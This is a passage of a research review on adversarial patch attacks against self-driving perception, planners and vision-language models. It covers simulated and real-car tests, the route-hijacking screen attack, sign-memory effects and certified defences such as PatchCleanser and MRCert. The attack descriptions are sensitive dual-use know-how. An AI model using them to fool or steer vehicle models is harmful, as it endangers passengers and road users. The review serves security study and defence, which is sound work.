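The Camry test used no patch on the road, so it showed what the car does once the lane model fails, but not whether a full-sized patch would make the model fail. It also tested the car's backup systems, which the simulator had left out. Automatic emergency braking never activated. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, but on average only 0.46 seconds before impact. The lane-departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same false lane data.

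These results are now mainly of historical interest because the study used OpenPilot software from around 2020. They still show clearly how a patch can take effect before the driver can react and also disable a warning that relies on the data the patch corrupts.

### Planners that choose a path from images

Many newer driving systems have no separate detector and tracker to attack. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) studied four planners that score a fixed set of possible paths from the camera images and select the highest-scoring one. None checks the selected path with a separate safety filter. A patch therefore doesn't have to hide anything if it can change the scores enough for the planner to select an unsafe path.

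They tested the planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded drives. NAVSIM checks whether a planned path would lead to a collision, but the test is not closed-loop, because the planner's choices don't change later camera images and other road users don't react. The attacker had white-box knowledge and used one pattern for each planner, which the researchers pasted digitally onto vehicles in the scene. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the planner was at fault for a collision.

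| Planner | No patch | Random pattern | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The collisions were mainly frontal, and the rates of leaving the road or driving the wrong way changed little. Results differed greatly between planners. The patch increased DiffusionDrive's collision rate about tenfold but added little to GTRS-DP's, which was already high. GTRS-Dense had the lowest collision rate under attack. Combining several learned safety scores may help it, but GTRS-Aug also combines such scores and fared much worse.

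The study also reports an "attack success rate" of 51% to 69% for the optimised patches, but random patterns scored 42% to 55%, so the collision rates are better evidence. The collision rates could be lower on roads outside the benchmark, because Bouzidi and colleagues optimised each patch across the benchmark's scenes.

Access to the image data made the attack far stronger. Collision rates rose to between 26% and 51% when the attacker could slightly change every pixel of the front camera's image and adapt the changes to each frame.

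Other driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, such as a description of the scene and a recommended action. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* tested three such systems, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in CARLA. In one scenario, a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model miss a pedestrian at a crossing. In the other, a patch on a motorway billboard was meant to make it recommend a right turn towards a concrete barrier.

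With a patch, the models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76% of frames, compared with 4% to 6% without one. The study describes its experiments as closed-loop, but it scored these recommendations, not crashes or the car's path. Its results are therefore best read as failures of the models in a simulated drive.

They do, however, provide some evidence that errors are correlated from frame to frame. The researchers examined 8 to 12 frames per drive, half a second apart, and the longest run of unsafe recommendations averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames. If errors occurred independently at the same rate, the longest run in ten frames would be about five or six. The difference is modest, but a run of seven frames means more than three seconds of unsafe recommendations, and a tracker-like filter that waits for three to five frames to agree would not remove it.

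Detecting the hazard did not guarantee safe advice either. With the patch in view, LeapVAD's output still mentioned the pedestrian in 48% of frames but recommended driving on in 68%, so it must have done both in some frames. A defence that only restores missing objects would not correct this error.

### Patches that stay in view

A moving car soon passes a roadside patch, so the patch can act only briefly. Two closed-loop studies from 2026 avoided this limit by putting the pattern on something that moves with the car.

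The first, *Beyond Crash*, describes JackZebra, an attack meant to lead the victim's car to the wrong destination without a crash. The attacker's car drives ahead of the victim with a screen on its back. It films the victim and changes the pattern on the screen when the victim strays from the route the attacker wants.

In CARLA tests on 39 routes with one to three junctions, the attack brought the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 routes with each of two driving systems, SimLingo and TCP. Success fell slightly on longer routes. Each system followed 10 of the 13 routes with three junctions, compared with 12 or 13 of those with one, depending on the system. Some failures came from crashes of the simulation software, and others from traffic lights or narrow roads that separated the two cars.

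Only extreme conditions affected the attack. On one route, it worked fully in 11 of 14 combinations of weather and light. In two of the other three, heavy rain blurred the pattern, and in the third, a reflection off the leading car changed the pattern's colours.

The route tests did not include a leading car with a blank screen, so part of the effect may come from a tendency to follow the car in front. But the pattern had some influence, because after it changed, the victim's steering moved in the intended direction 73% to 78% of the time, whereas a figure near 50% would be more likely if the pattern had no effect.

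The severity of this attack is hard to rate. The victim car ran no red lights and drove much as usual, except that it failed to make a second required stop at two of five stop signs. Counting only collisions would suggest little harm, but a passenger whom the car delivers to an attacker could be in serious danger. The attack is also hard to carry out, because the attacker must stay in front of one particular car and, in the main tests, needs a copy of its driving model or a similar one.

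The second study, *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), put the pattern on pedestrians' T-shirts. It looked like a red flower but was designed to make the car detect a stop sign. One shirt was too small to have much effect, so the study also split the pattern between two people who lined up from the camera's viewpoint. The pedestrians either stood still or walked along the pavement at about the car's speed. The table shows how often SimLingo made a full stop because of a false stop sign, in ten runs per setting.

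| Setting | Standing still | Walking with the car |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, optimised pattern | 0 | 0 |
| Two pedestrians, optimised pattern | 0 | 5 |
| Two pedestrians, ordinary flower picture | 0 | 3 |
| Two pedestrians, plain shirts | 0 | 1 |

The evidence that movement matters is stronger than the evidence that the optimised pattern does. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. That probability is about 0.03 for movement (five stops against none), 0.65 for the optimised pattern against the ordinary flower, and 0.14 for the optimised pattern against plain shirts. Ten runs are too few to show that the optimised pattern added anything to a red flower that already resembles a stop sign. As with printed pictures in general, a defence aimed only at optimised patterns could miss the ordinary flower.

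### Small physical cars

Physical tests on small vehicles add real cameras and motors at little risk. In *Beyond Crash*, a model car carrying a phone screen drove ahead of a second model car controlled by TCP, in two indoor settings. Without a patch, the second car steered almost straight. A "left" pattern made it steer about 20 degrees to the left on average, and "right" patterns made it steer 10 to 13 degrees to the right. This confirms that the patterns can steer a model car through a real camera, but the test used a fixed sequence of patterns and did not reproduce the hijacking of a whole route.

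In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) ran ten trials of each attack on a small wheeled robot that followed a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. Each trial had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack. They did not test a printed patch. The closest attack they tested altered the scene by projecting false lane lines onto the floor.

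The projected false lines changed the steering by 0.27 on the robot's scale, compared with 0.42 for a pixel perturbation and 0.72 for direct tampering with the steering command. Projecting the lines had almost no effect on the robot's computer, but the pixel perturbation, which the computer had to calculate while driving, cut the frame rate by 68.5%. Monitoring the computer's workload might therefore catch this kind of pixel attack, but would probably miss an attack that changes the scene.

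These tests measured steering rather than crashes, and a vehicle has much more time to recover at low speed. In half a second, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 75 centimetres, while a car at 30 miles per hour covers almost 7 metres.

### The failure chains that researchers have demonstrated

The taxonomy by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues treats an attack as a chain of five stages: a change in the environment, the model's input, its wrong output, the vehicle's action and the resulting failure. The table arranges the driving tests by these stages.

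| Change in the scene | Wrong output | Result | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a stop sign (Wang and colleagues) | Missed sign | Car ran the stop line | Closed-loop simulation with miss rates from a real road |
| Pattern on a shirt (Wang and colleagues) | Missed pedestrian | Car hit the pedestrian | Closed-loop simulation with miss rates from real videos |
| Patch on the road (Sato and colleagues) | Shifted lane | Car hit a barrier or truck | Closed-loop simulation |
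| Patch on another vehicle (Bouzidi and colleagues) | Unsafe path scored highest | Planned path led to a collision | Not closed-loop |
| Patch on a bus shelter or billboard (*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*) | False description of the scene | Unsafe recommendation | Simulation without a scored driving outcome |
| Screen on a leading car (*Beyond Crash*) | Wrong path | Car reached the attacker's destination | Closed-loop simulation |
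| Patterns on two walking pedestrians (Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues) | False stop sign | Car stopped without need | Closed-loop simulation |
| Projected lane lines (Nguyen and colleagues) | False lane | Robot changed its steering | Small physical vehicle |

The closed-loop tests cover attacks that hide objects, create false ones or misdirect steering, so more than one type of error can cause system-level failures. But none of these studies showed a printed patch making a full-sized car crash or leave its lane, and the Camry test, which came closest, did not use a patch.

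### What simulation can and cannot show about severity

A simulator lets researchers crash a car repeatedly at any speed, which is its main advantage for rating severity. It can show what the car hits and how fast it is moving at the time. Most of these studies instead count each run as a success or a failure, and this hides large differences in harm. If a car brakes at a rate a but starts d metres too late, its speed at the stop line is

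v = √(2·a·d)

A car braking at 6 metres per second squared crosses the stop line at about 5 miles per hour if it starts braking half a metre late, and at about 24 miles per hour if it starts 10 metres late. Wang and colleagues would count each as one violation, but only the second is likely to cause a serious crash. A simulator could easily record the speed at the line, but turning it into a probability of injury would require data from real crashes.

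The result also depends on which parts of the car the simulator includes. A radar or laser sensor that cross-checks the camera could prevent some of these failures, although the Camry's emergency braking, which might have been expected to do so, did not. The choice of driving software matters just as much. Of the 27 driving systems available in CARLA for the pedestrian attack study, only SimLingo reliably obeyed stop signs. Hiding a stop sign from one of the others might change nothing, because that system might not have stopped anyway.

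A small number of test runs cannot rule out rare failures. An attack that never succeeds in ten runs could still have a true success rate of up to about 26% at 95% confidence, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. This matters most for a patch that stays in place. If 1,000 susceptible cars pass it each day and it causes a failure in 1% of them, about ten cars will fail each day, although a ten-run test would most likely have shown no failures.

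## Tests on commercial vehicles and deployed cameras

Carmakers don't publish the AI models in their cars, so researchers who test a car on sale have to work much as an outside attacker would, by putting up an altered sign or a sticker and watching what the car does. The earliest tests each involved only one or two car models. They showed that an altered scene can affect a commercial car, but not how many car models are vulnerable.

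### Stickers and tape on early Teslas

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reported that stickers on the road made a Tesla steer into the lane for oncoming traffic. The lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, tested 2018 software for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. According to the paper, the attack did not require hacking into the car first.

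According to IFLScience's *Hackers Make Tesla Autopilot Swerve Into Oncoming Traffic Using Just Stickers*, the team first tried to hide a lane by blurring its left marking, but the car still recognised the lane. Creating a false lane took only three stickers.

Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes. This controllability argument fails if the car leaves its lane faster than a driver can react, as OpenPilot did in the road-patch simulations. According to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, Tesla also said that the work took "an extraordinary amount of time, effort, and skill", but somebody who copies the stickers needs much less of all three. Tesla had already fixed the separate flaws that let the lab break into the car's computer, but it announced no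 change to lane recognition in its reply.

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a simpler attack. Researchers at the security company designed stickers that fooled a sign classifier in the lab, then put them on a 35 mph sign in front of two 2016 Teslas with Mobileye cameras. The cameras read the sign as 85, and still did after the researchers had reduced the stickers to a short strip of black tape. With one version of the cruise control, the car then began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the tester braked well before it reached that speed.

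The tape worked as well as the carefully designed stickers, although, like the stripes that confuse stereo cameras, it was not strictly an adversarial patch.

According to Beene's *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (2020), Mobileye responded that people could misread the sign too, and that it had designed the camera to assist a driver, not to drive the car. The comparison with people is doubtful, because McAfee reports that many who saw the sign didn't notice the tape, so they presumably still read 35. TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding* reported that Tesla said it would not fix that generation of cars. Mobileye said its newer cameras handled such cases, and the one 2020 vehicle that McAfee tried did not seem vulnerable, though the testing was very limited.

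Attacks also succeeded in other early tests. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed speed-limit signs, designed without access to the model, consistently fooled a production car in real driving. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* demonstrated an attack on an off-the-shelf driver-assistance unit. A drone could carry out this attack, so the attacker did not have to be there.

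### Published attacks on four recent cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues asked whether such attacks work across products. They presented the study at NDSS 2025, a security conference. Several of them had also worked on the 2023 stop-sign simulations.

The researchers tested four cars, which they call C1 to C4 to protect the makers. The four come from a list of five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. At least 13 of the 15 best-selling brands in the US offered camera-based sign recognition. Tesla was one of them, although McAfee's impression in 2020 was that Tesla's newest cars did not read signs at all.

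The researchers chose three published sign-hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests. They rebuilt each attack on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six patches for stop signs and six for 25 mph signs. On an empty rooftop car park in afternoon sun, they drove each car towards each sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed-limit sign.

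| Car and sign | Patches that hid the sign | Does the car remember the sign's location? |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2, stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Both successful patches worked in all three runs, and the other 28 combinations failed in all three. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. The published rates also did not predict which attack would do best. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, never worked here, although it had fooled a commercial car in its original paper. The attack with the lowest rate, 18.9%, hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs when built on Faster R-CNN, but in none when built on YOLOv5.

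With only three runs, an attack that fails every time could still have a true success rate of up to 63% at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues consider the failures reliable because the camera gets many chances to detect the sign in each run. They add that the tests took over two hours per car, and that the light would have changed during a much longer session. They also estimate that their results represent at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by all five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four.

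The low average is less reassuring for the owner of a C2, because an attacker could rent that model, try six patches in an afternoon and learn which two work. An attack on one particular model can therefore be highly feasible even when a patch chosen without testing fails against most cars.

### How remembering a sign changes the outcome

The researchers found that three of the four cars store a sign's type and location and delete them only after passing that spot. They showed each stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the sign's former position. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign stored in every run, while C1 never did. An ordinary tracker typically drops an object within about three seconds.

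This memory makes signs harder to hide, because a patch must fool the camera at every moment when the car could store the sign. It also makes false signs easier to create, since the patch has to succeed only once.

Suppose the car can detect a sign from d metres away, drives at speed v and needs t seconds to store a sign. The approach then contains m = d/(v·t) chances to store it. If a patch succeeds at each chance with probability x, independently of the others, the two success rates are

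hiding = xᵐ and creating = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and creating succeeds 97% of the time, even though the patch fools the model equally often in both cases. Wang and colleagues prove that creating is never harder than hiding when the success rates at each distance are the same. But the size of this gap depends on the independence assumption. If a patch either fools the camera on the whole approach or not at all, both rates are 50%. Errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so the real gap is probably smaller than the formula gives.

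The researchers then printed published attacks, measured them outdoors against research models and applied a version of the formula that allows x to vary with distance. For one method, the estimated success rate with white-box knowledge was 45% for hiding a stop sign and 88% for creating one. When the patches were transferred to six other models, the rates were 12% and 64%. The researchers did not test sign-creating attacks on the four cars, so the advantage of creating signs over hiding them remains a prediction for commercial systems. Tencent's experience with lanes is consistent with that prediction, although a lane is not a stored sign.

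Memory cannot explain all of the test results either, and differences between the makers' models probably matter at least as much. C1 has no such memory and resisted all six patches, while C2 has it and was the only car that any patch fooled.

The slow driving also made the signs harder to hide. If a car can detect a sign from 30 metres and needs one second to store it, it gets about 13 attempts at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. A patch that blocks 80% of attempts would hide the sign for the whole approach about 5% of the time at 5 mph and 61% of the time at 30 mph.

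This way of counting has another weakness for a car that brakes by itself, because an attack counts as failed if the car stores the sign five metres before the line, when it may be too late to stop. One of the tested attacks, a detector version of the stickers by Eykholt and colleagues, hid the sign almost always beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. At 30 mph, with one second needed to store a sign, the formula gives this attack a 15% chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach, but an 85% chance of hiding it until the car is 15 metres away, which is roughly the car's stopping distance. The 85% falls to 4% if the car can store a sign from a single frame. The tests established that one second is enough, but not whether a shorter time would be.

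### The wrapped Toyota

In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen and the video producer Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a roadside camera at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas. The camera was made by Flock, whose systems read number plates and identify vehicles. The pattern is supposed to stop the software from recognising a car, although the camera still records.

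TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes Swearingen as saying, "We proved it was effective." He also said that he had run about 31 million tests and that his patterns could defeat all 11 open-source detectors he had tried. The claim about 11 detectors comes from his own test system, while the conference demonstration involved one car and one camera. Motorionline's *Toyota Yaris 'invisibile'* (2026) merged the two, reporting that the wrapped car had fooled 11 algorithms at Def Con. The headline of Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* stated that Flock's cameras couldn't recognise the Toyota as a car, but the article cautioned that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

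The video, described in Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), showed a weaker effect. The camera classified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with over 90% confidence, and according to Swearingen it saves a photo only at 75% or above. It still detected the car after the team wrapped the bodywork, and at times the pattern seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only after the team covered the windows too. Carscoops mentions no trial with a plain wrap, so hiding the windows may have mattered more than the pattern.

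Swearingen has a commercial interest in the result. His crowdfunding campaign for patterned clothing had raised more than $130,000, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* In Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier worries that such clothing is "mostly security theater" and sees no reason to trust it without serious testing.

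This case provides little evidence about driving systems. If Swearingen is right about the threshold, a fall in confidence from 90% to 74% is enough to avoid a Flock photo, but a driving system might still brake for an object at 74%. Such a system also captures the car ahead in many frames and may have radar. However, a wrap bought for privacy might make a car harder for the driver-assistance system in the vehicle behind to detect, and that possibility deserves a test.

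### Malicious attacks on public roads

All these cases were demonstrations, and none of the works describing them reports a malicious patch attack on a public road. Such attacks may still have happened, and ruling them out would require at least a search of crash databases and regulators' files. The closest thing to a record is Tesla's statement, in its reply to Tencent Keen Security Lab, that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in the lab's report. That statement covers one company up to 2019, and only the attacks that Tesla could recognise.

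Gupta and Passerone cite two real crashes, a fatal one in Florida involving Tesla's Autopilot and an Uber test car's collision with a pedestrian in Arizona, as examples of unreliable vision systems, not of attacks. An attack could easily be mistaken for another such failure. To recognise it, investigators would have to find the patch before somebody removed it and show that it caused the error, preferably using saved camera images.

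Ordinary errors can also hide attacks on roadside cameras. Flock claims 99% accuracy on 20 billion vehicles a month. Hughes (2026) calculates in *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working* that this still leaves 200 million mistakes a month. A few hundred misreadings caused by patches would not stand out among these.

How much an empty record tells a risk assessor depends on the chance q that somebody recognises an attack. If N attacks happen, the probability that nobody recognises any of them is

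(1 − q)ᴺ

If there had been 20 attacks, each with a 5% chance of being recognised, there would be a 36% chance that none was on record. If each had a 50% chance of being recognised, the chance of an empty record would fall to about one in a million. Nobody has measured how likely a patch attack is to be recognised, so an assessor cannot reliably estimate the attack rate from the lack of known cases.

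The small number of known attacks may instead reflect a lack of motive. Steve Povolny, who led McAfee's threat research, told Beene in 2020 that attackers were unlikely to use the tape trick until cars were truly autonomous. Robotaxis now carry passengers without a driver, so the scarcity of known attacks before they arrived is a poor guide to the future. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor then at Duke University, stressed that an attacker needs little access: "you just have to access the world that we're in". This is compatible with Povolny's view, because she was discussing feasibility rather than motive. An assessor who knows of no attacks might therefore assume that few people are trying, but has no reason to lower the ratings for feasibility or severity.

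## Defences backed by a mathematical proof

Wang, Xie and colleagues tried six patches on a car they call C1, and none hid the stop sign from it. Tests of particular patches cannot rule out that another patch would work. A certified defence can rule this out for some images by proving that no patch up to a stated size can change the model's prediction, wherever the patch sits in the image and however much the attacker knows about the model and the defence.

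Suppose an attacker may fill one square of p by p pixels, anywhere in an image x, with any colours. Let A(x) be the set of all images that could result. A defended model D has a certificate for x, whose true label is y, if

D(x') = y for every x' in A(x)

A patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, each with 256 possible levels. That makes too many possible patches to test one by one, so the proof has to cover all of them at once.

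Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that have a certificate. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) explains that this figure is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. An image without a certificate may still be safe, because the proof can fail even when no working patch exists.

### Tracking every value a patch could cause

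*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) showed that attackers who knew about two earlier defences could easily defeat them, then proposed the first certified patch defence. Its method, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the network with a range. A pixel under the patch gets the range 0 to 1 because it could have any brightness, while a pixel outside the patch keeps its exact value.

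The ranges in each layer follow from those in the layer before. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − 3b + 1, where pixel a is under the patch and pixel b is outside it with a value of 0.4. The neuron's output must then lie between −0.2 and 1.8. For a whole layer with weights W and constants v, the limits are

highest = W·c + |W|·r + v and lowest = W·c − |W|·r + v

where c holds the midpoints of the input ranges and r holds half their widths. At the end of the network, every label has a range of possible scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no patch at that location can change the answer. The calculation must succeed for every location, and a 5-pixel patch has (32 − 5 + 1)² = 784 of them in an image 32 pixels square.

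The ranges are usually too wide because the method assumes that all the neurons can reach their extremes at once, even when no single patch could cause this. Chiang and colleagues therefore trained their networks to keep the ranges narrow, which reduced accuracy on images without a patch. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, undefended networks labelled 66.5% of images correctly, compared with 33.9% for the defended ones. The defended networks had certificates against a 5-pixel patch for 24.9% of images. When the researchers attacked these networks, accuracy fell to 29.1%, so the worst possible attack would leave it between roughly 25% and 29%.

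Handwritten digits were easier, and the method certified 91.6% of images against a 2-pixel patch. With a larger network, it certified 30.3% of CIFAR-10 images against the 5-pixel patch. Training that network on every patch location would have taken almost 15 days, so Chiang and colleagues used a sample of locations. They thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

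### Limiting how much of the image each feature sees

Later defences changed the network's design so that a patch could affect only a small part of its calculations. In an ordinary network, each feature in a late layer may depend on the entire image, so one patch can corrupt all of them. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) compares PatchGuard, De-randomized Smoothing and BagCert, which use features or predictions that each depend on a small region of the image.

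A simple version with voting shows why this helps. Suppose a network looks at an image 224 pixels square through windows 17 pixels wide that start 8 pixels apart, which gives 26 × 26 = 676 windows, and each window votes for a label. A patch 32 pixels wide overlaps at most

⌈(32 + 17 − 1) / 8⌉ = 6

windows along each axis, so it can corrupt at most 36 votes. At worst, all 36 switch from the correct label to its closest rival. If the correct label leads by more than 72 votes, it still wins, whatever the patch looks like.

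Defences that rely on small windows are less accurate because a small window often contains too little to identify an object. Xiang and colleagues put the best ImageNet accuracy of these defences at around 55% without any attack, compared with 80% to 90% for undefended models. A carmaker using one would have to accept many more ordinary errors to protect against an attack that may never happen.

### Double masking

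PatchCleanser avoids this loss by covering parts of the image instead of changing the classifier. If a mask hides the whole patch, the classifier receives only genuine pixels, and it can usually still recognise an object with a piece missing. Because the patch's location is unknown, the defence tries masks all over the image and then has to determine which prediction is correct.

The masks must be large enough that no patch can slip between them. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions along each axis, the distance s between positions and the mask width m are

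s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the masks are 64 pixels wide and start 33 pixels apart. Neighbouring masks therefore overlap by 31 pixels, one less than the patch width, so any patch that sticks out of one mask fits inside another. Six positions along each axis give 36 masks.

The defence then works as follows:

1. It classifies the image 36 times, once with each mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that label.
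2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the most common one, keeps that mask in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. If adding a second mask never changes the answer, it returns that answer.
3. If no minority answer passes this check, it returns the most common answer from step 1.

To certify a test image, the researchers classify the clean version under each of the 36 masks alone and under all 630 pairs of different masks. If every answer matches the true label, the defence will also return that label for any patched version of the image.

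The proof covers each way the defence could return a wrong label. In step 1, at least one mask hides the patch completely. The image under that mask is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the answer for that mask is correct. The 36 answers therefore cannot all agree on a wrong label.

A wrong minority answer cannot pass step 2 either. It must come from a mask that leaves some of the patch visible. One of the second masks will hide the patch and restore the correct answer, and the defence rejects the wrong answer because of that change.

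The defence also cannot reach step 3 with a wrong label in the majority. If the majority were wrong, the mask that hides the patch would give a correct minority label. Adding any second mask would produce a clean image under two masks, which the classifier has already labelled correctly, so step 2 would have returned the correct label. The proof does not depend on how the attacker chose the pattern, so it holds even for a white-box attacker who knows the defence.

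Xiang and colleagues tested the defence on ImageNet with a patch covering 2% of the image, about 32 pixels square. Clean accuracy is accuracy without a patch. The times are for one image on 2021 equipment.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% | 672 ms |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44 ms |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% | 14 ms |
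| De-randomized Smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 4,740 ms |

The same classifier without a defence scored 84.8%, so double masking lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, it took 672 milliseconds, in which a car at 30 miles per hour travels 9 metres. Using fewer and larger masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%. Newer chips and parallel processing would shorten both times.

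An attacker might also use the defence to slow the car's software. A clean image usually needs 36 classifications, but a patch that causes many different answers could force the defence to check up to 666 masked images. Xiang and colleagues describe an alternative in which the maximum number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of masks. It has the same certified accuracy but slightly lower accuracy on clean images.

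### Extending the proof to object detection

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) adapts masking to defend object detectors against hiding attacks. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it runs an ordinary detector twice, hiding one side of the image and then the other. With one more run on the original image, the total is 121. The masks do not depend on the patch's size or shape, because any line that misses the patch leaves it entirely on one side, where one of the two masks hides it.

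One object may now appear in dozens of boxes. ObjectSeeker removes a box found on a masked image if more than 60% of it lies inside a box with the same label on the original image, and merges the similar boxes that remain. An attacker might try to exploit this clean-up by creating a false box that absorbs a good one. But to do so, the false box must cover more than 60% of the good box, so at least

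(0.6·B − O) / G

of the real object stays inside a box. B is the area of the good box, O is the part of it that lies outside the object, and G is the area of the object. If a good box of 100 square pixels has 10 outside the object, an absorbing box still covers at least 50 square pixels of the object. An object gets a certificate if, for every allowed patch position, some mask hides the patch and still leaves a box for which this value is above zero.

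The table shows the share of objects certified against a patch covering 1% of the image when each defence uses the same underlying detector. VOC and COCO are collections of everyday photographs. DetectorGuard is an earlier certified defence.

| Patch position | VOC, ObjectSeeker | VOC, DetectorGuard | COCO, ObjectSeeker | COCO, DetectorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 32.7% | 41.5% | 13.7% |
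| Close to the object | 46.7% | 25.1% | 28.8% | 8.0% |
| On the object | 18.0% | 12.0% | 15.5% | 3.0% |

The researchers set the detectors to find 80% of the VOC objects and 60% of the COCO objects without an attack, so these are the highest possible values. A billboard is usually far from the object it is meant to hide, and in that case the certificates cover much of what the detector can find. Stickers on signs and patterns on shirts fall under the bottom row, where most objects have no certificate.

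The guarantee also does not ensure that the detector locates a pedestrian accurately, which a planner needs. The box must have the right label and overlap the object, but a tiny overlap is enough, and so is a box that fills the entire image. A stricter version requires an intersection over union above 0.5 between the box and the object. It certified 48.3% of VOC objects, but only against patches far from them.

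ObjectSeeker could process 25 VOC images per second with eight graphics processors and other optimisations. Xiang and colleagues also evaluated it on KITTI, a collection of driving images, but a certificate covers only the bounding boxes in one image, not how the car uses them.

### Certificates for images that already contain a patch

PatchCleanser's certificates come from clean test images with known labels. A car on the road has neither, so its maker can use certified accuracy to estimate how the defence should perform on similar images, but not to determine whether a particular camera frame is safe.

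*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that running the check on the live image cannot certify a successfully attacked image. In this version, the label is accepted if every pair of masks gives the same answer as the unmasked image. If a clean image has a certificate and a patch then fools the classifier, the unmasked image gets the wrong label, while a mask that hides the patch restores the correct one. The answers therefore differ, and the attacked image gets no certificate.

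MRCert, published in October 2026, solves this by using up to four masks at a time, with one set of rules for images that appear clean and another for images that appear patched. The table shows its results on clean ImageNet images alongside those of VOT, a voting defence, and *PatchCURE* (2023), which can apply double masking to features inside the network instead of to the image. The last column gives the share of images that would still get a certificate after an attacker added any one patch of the stated width.

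| Defence | Patch width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Still certified once patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOT | 16 pixels | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| PatchCURE | 16 pixels | 81.6% | 63.5% | Impossible |
| MRCert | 16 pixels | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| VOT | 32 pixels | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE | 32 pixels | 81.4% | 53.4% | Impossible |
| MRCert | 32 pixels | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

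Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 images with 16-pixel patches. Of the images that then fooled the plain classifier, MRCert recovered and certified the correct label for 35.1%, while PatchCURE certified none.

Such a certificate means only that a patch has not changed the label. If the model would have misread the clean sign, it can misread the patched sign in the same way and still issue a certificate. MRCert is also slow, taking 34 hours on one graphics processor to certify the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

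None of the defences in the table reaches PatchCleanser's original certified accuracy of 62.1% against a 32-pixel patch, although the underlying models differ. With the same type of classifier, *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* used better training to raise PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 58.1% to 62.3% against a patch covering 3% of the image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) adapts double masking to extend the proofs to classifiers that give an image several labels, which suits a street scene better than a single label does. For segmentation, Zhou and colleagues point to Yatsura and colleagues' 2023 adaptation of De-randomized Smoothing.

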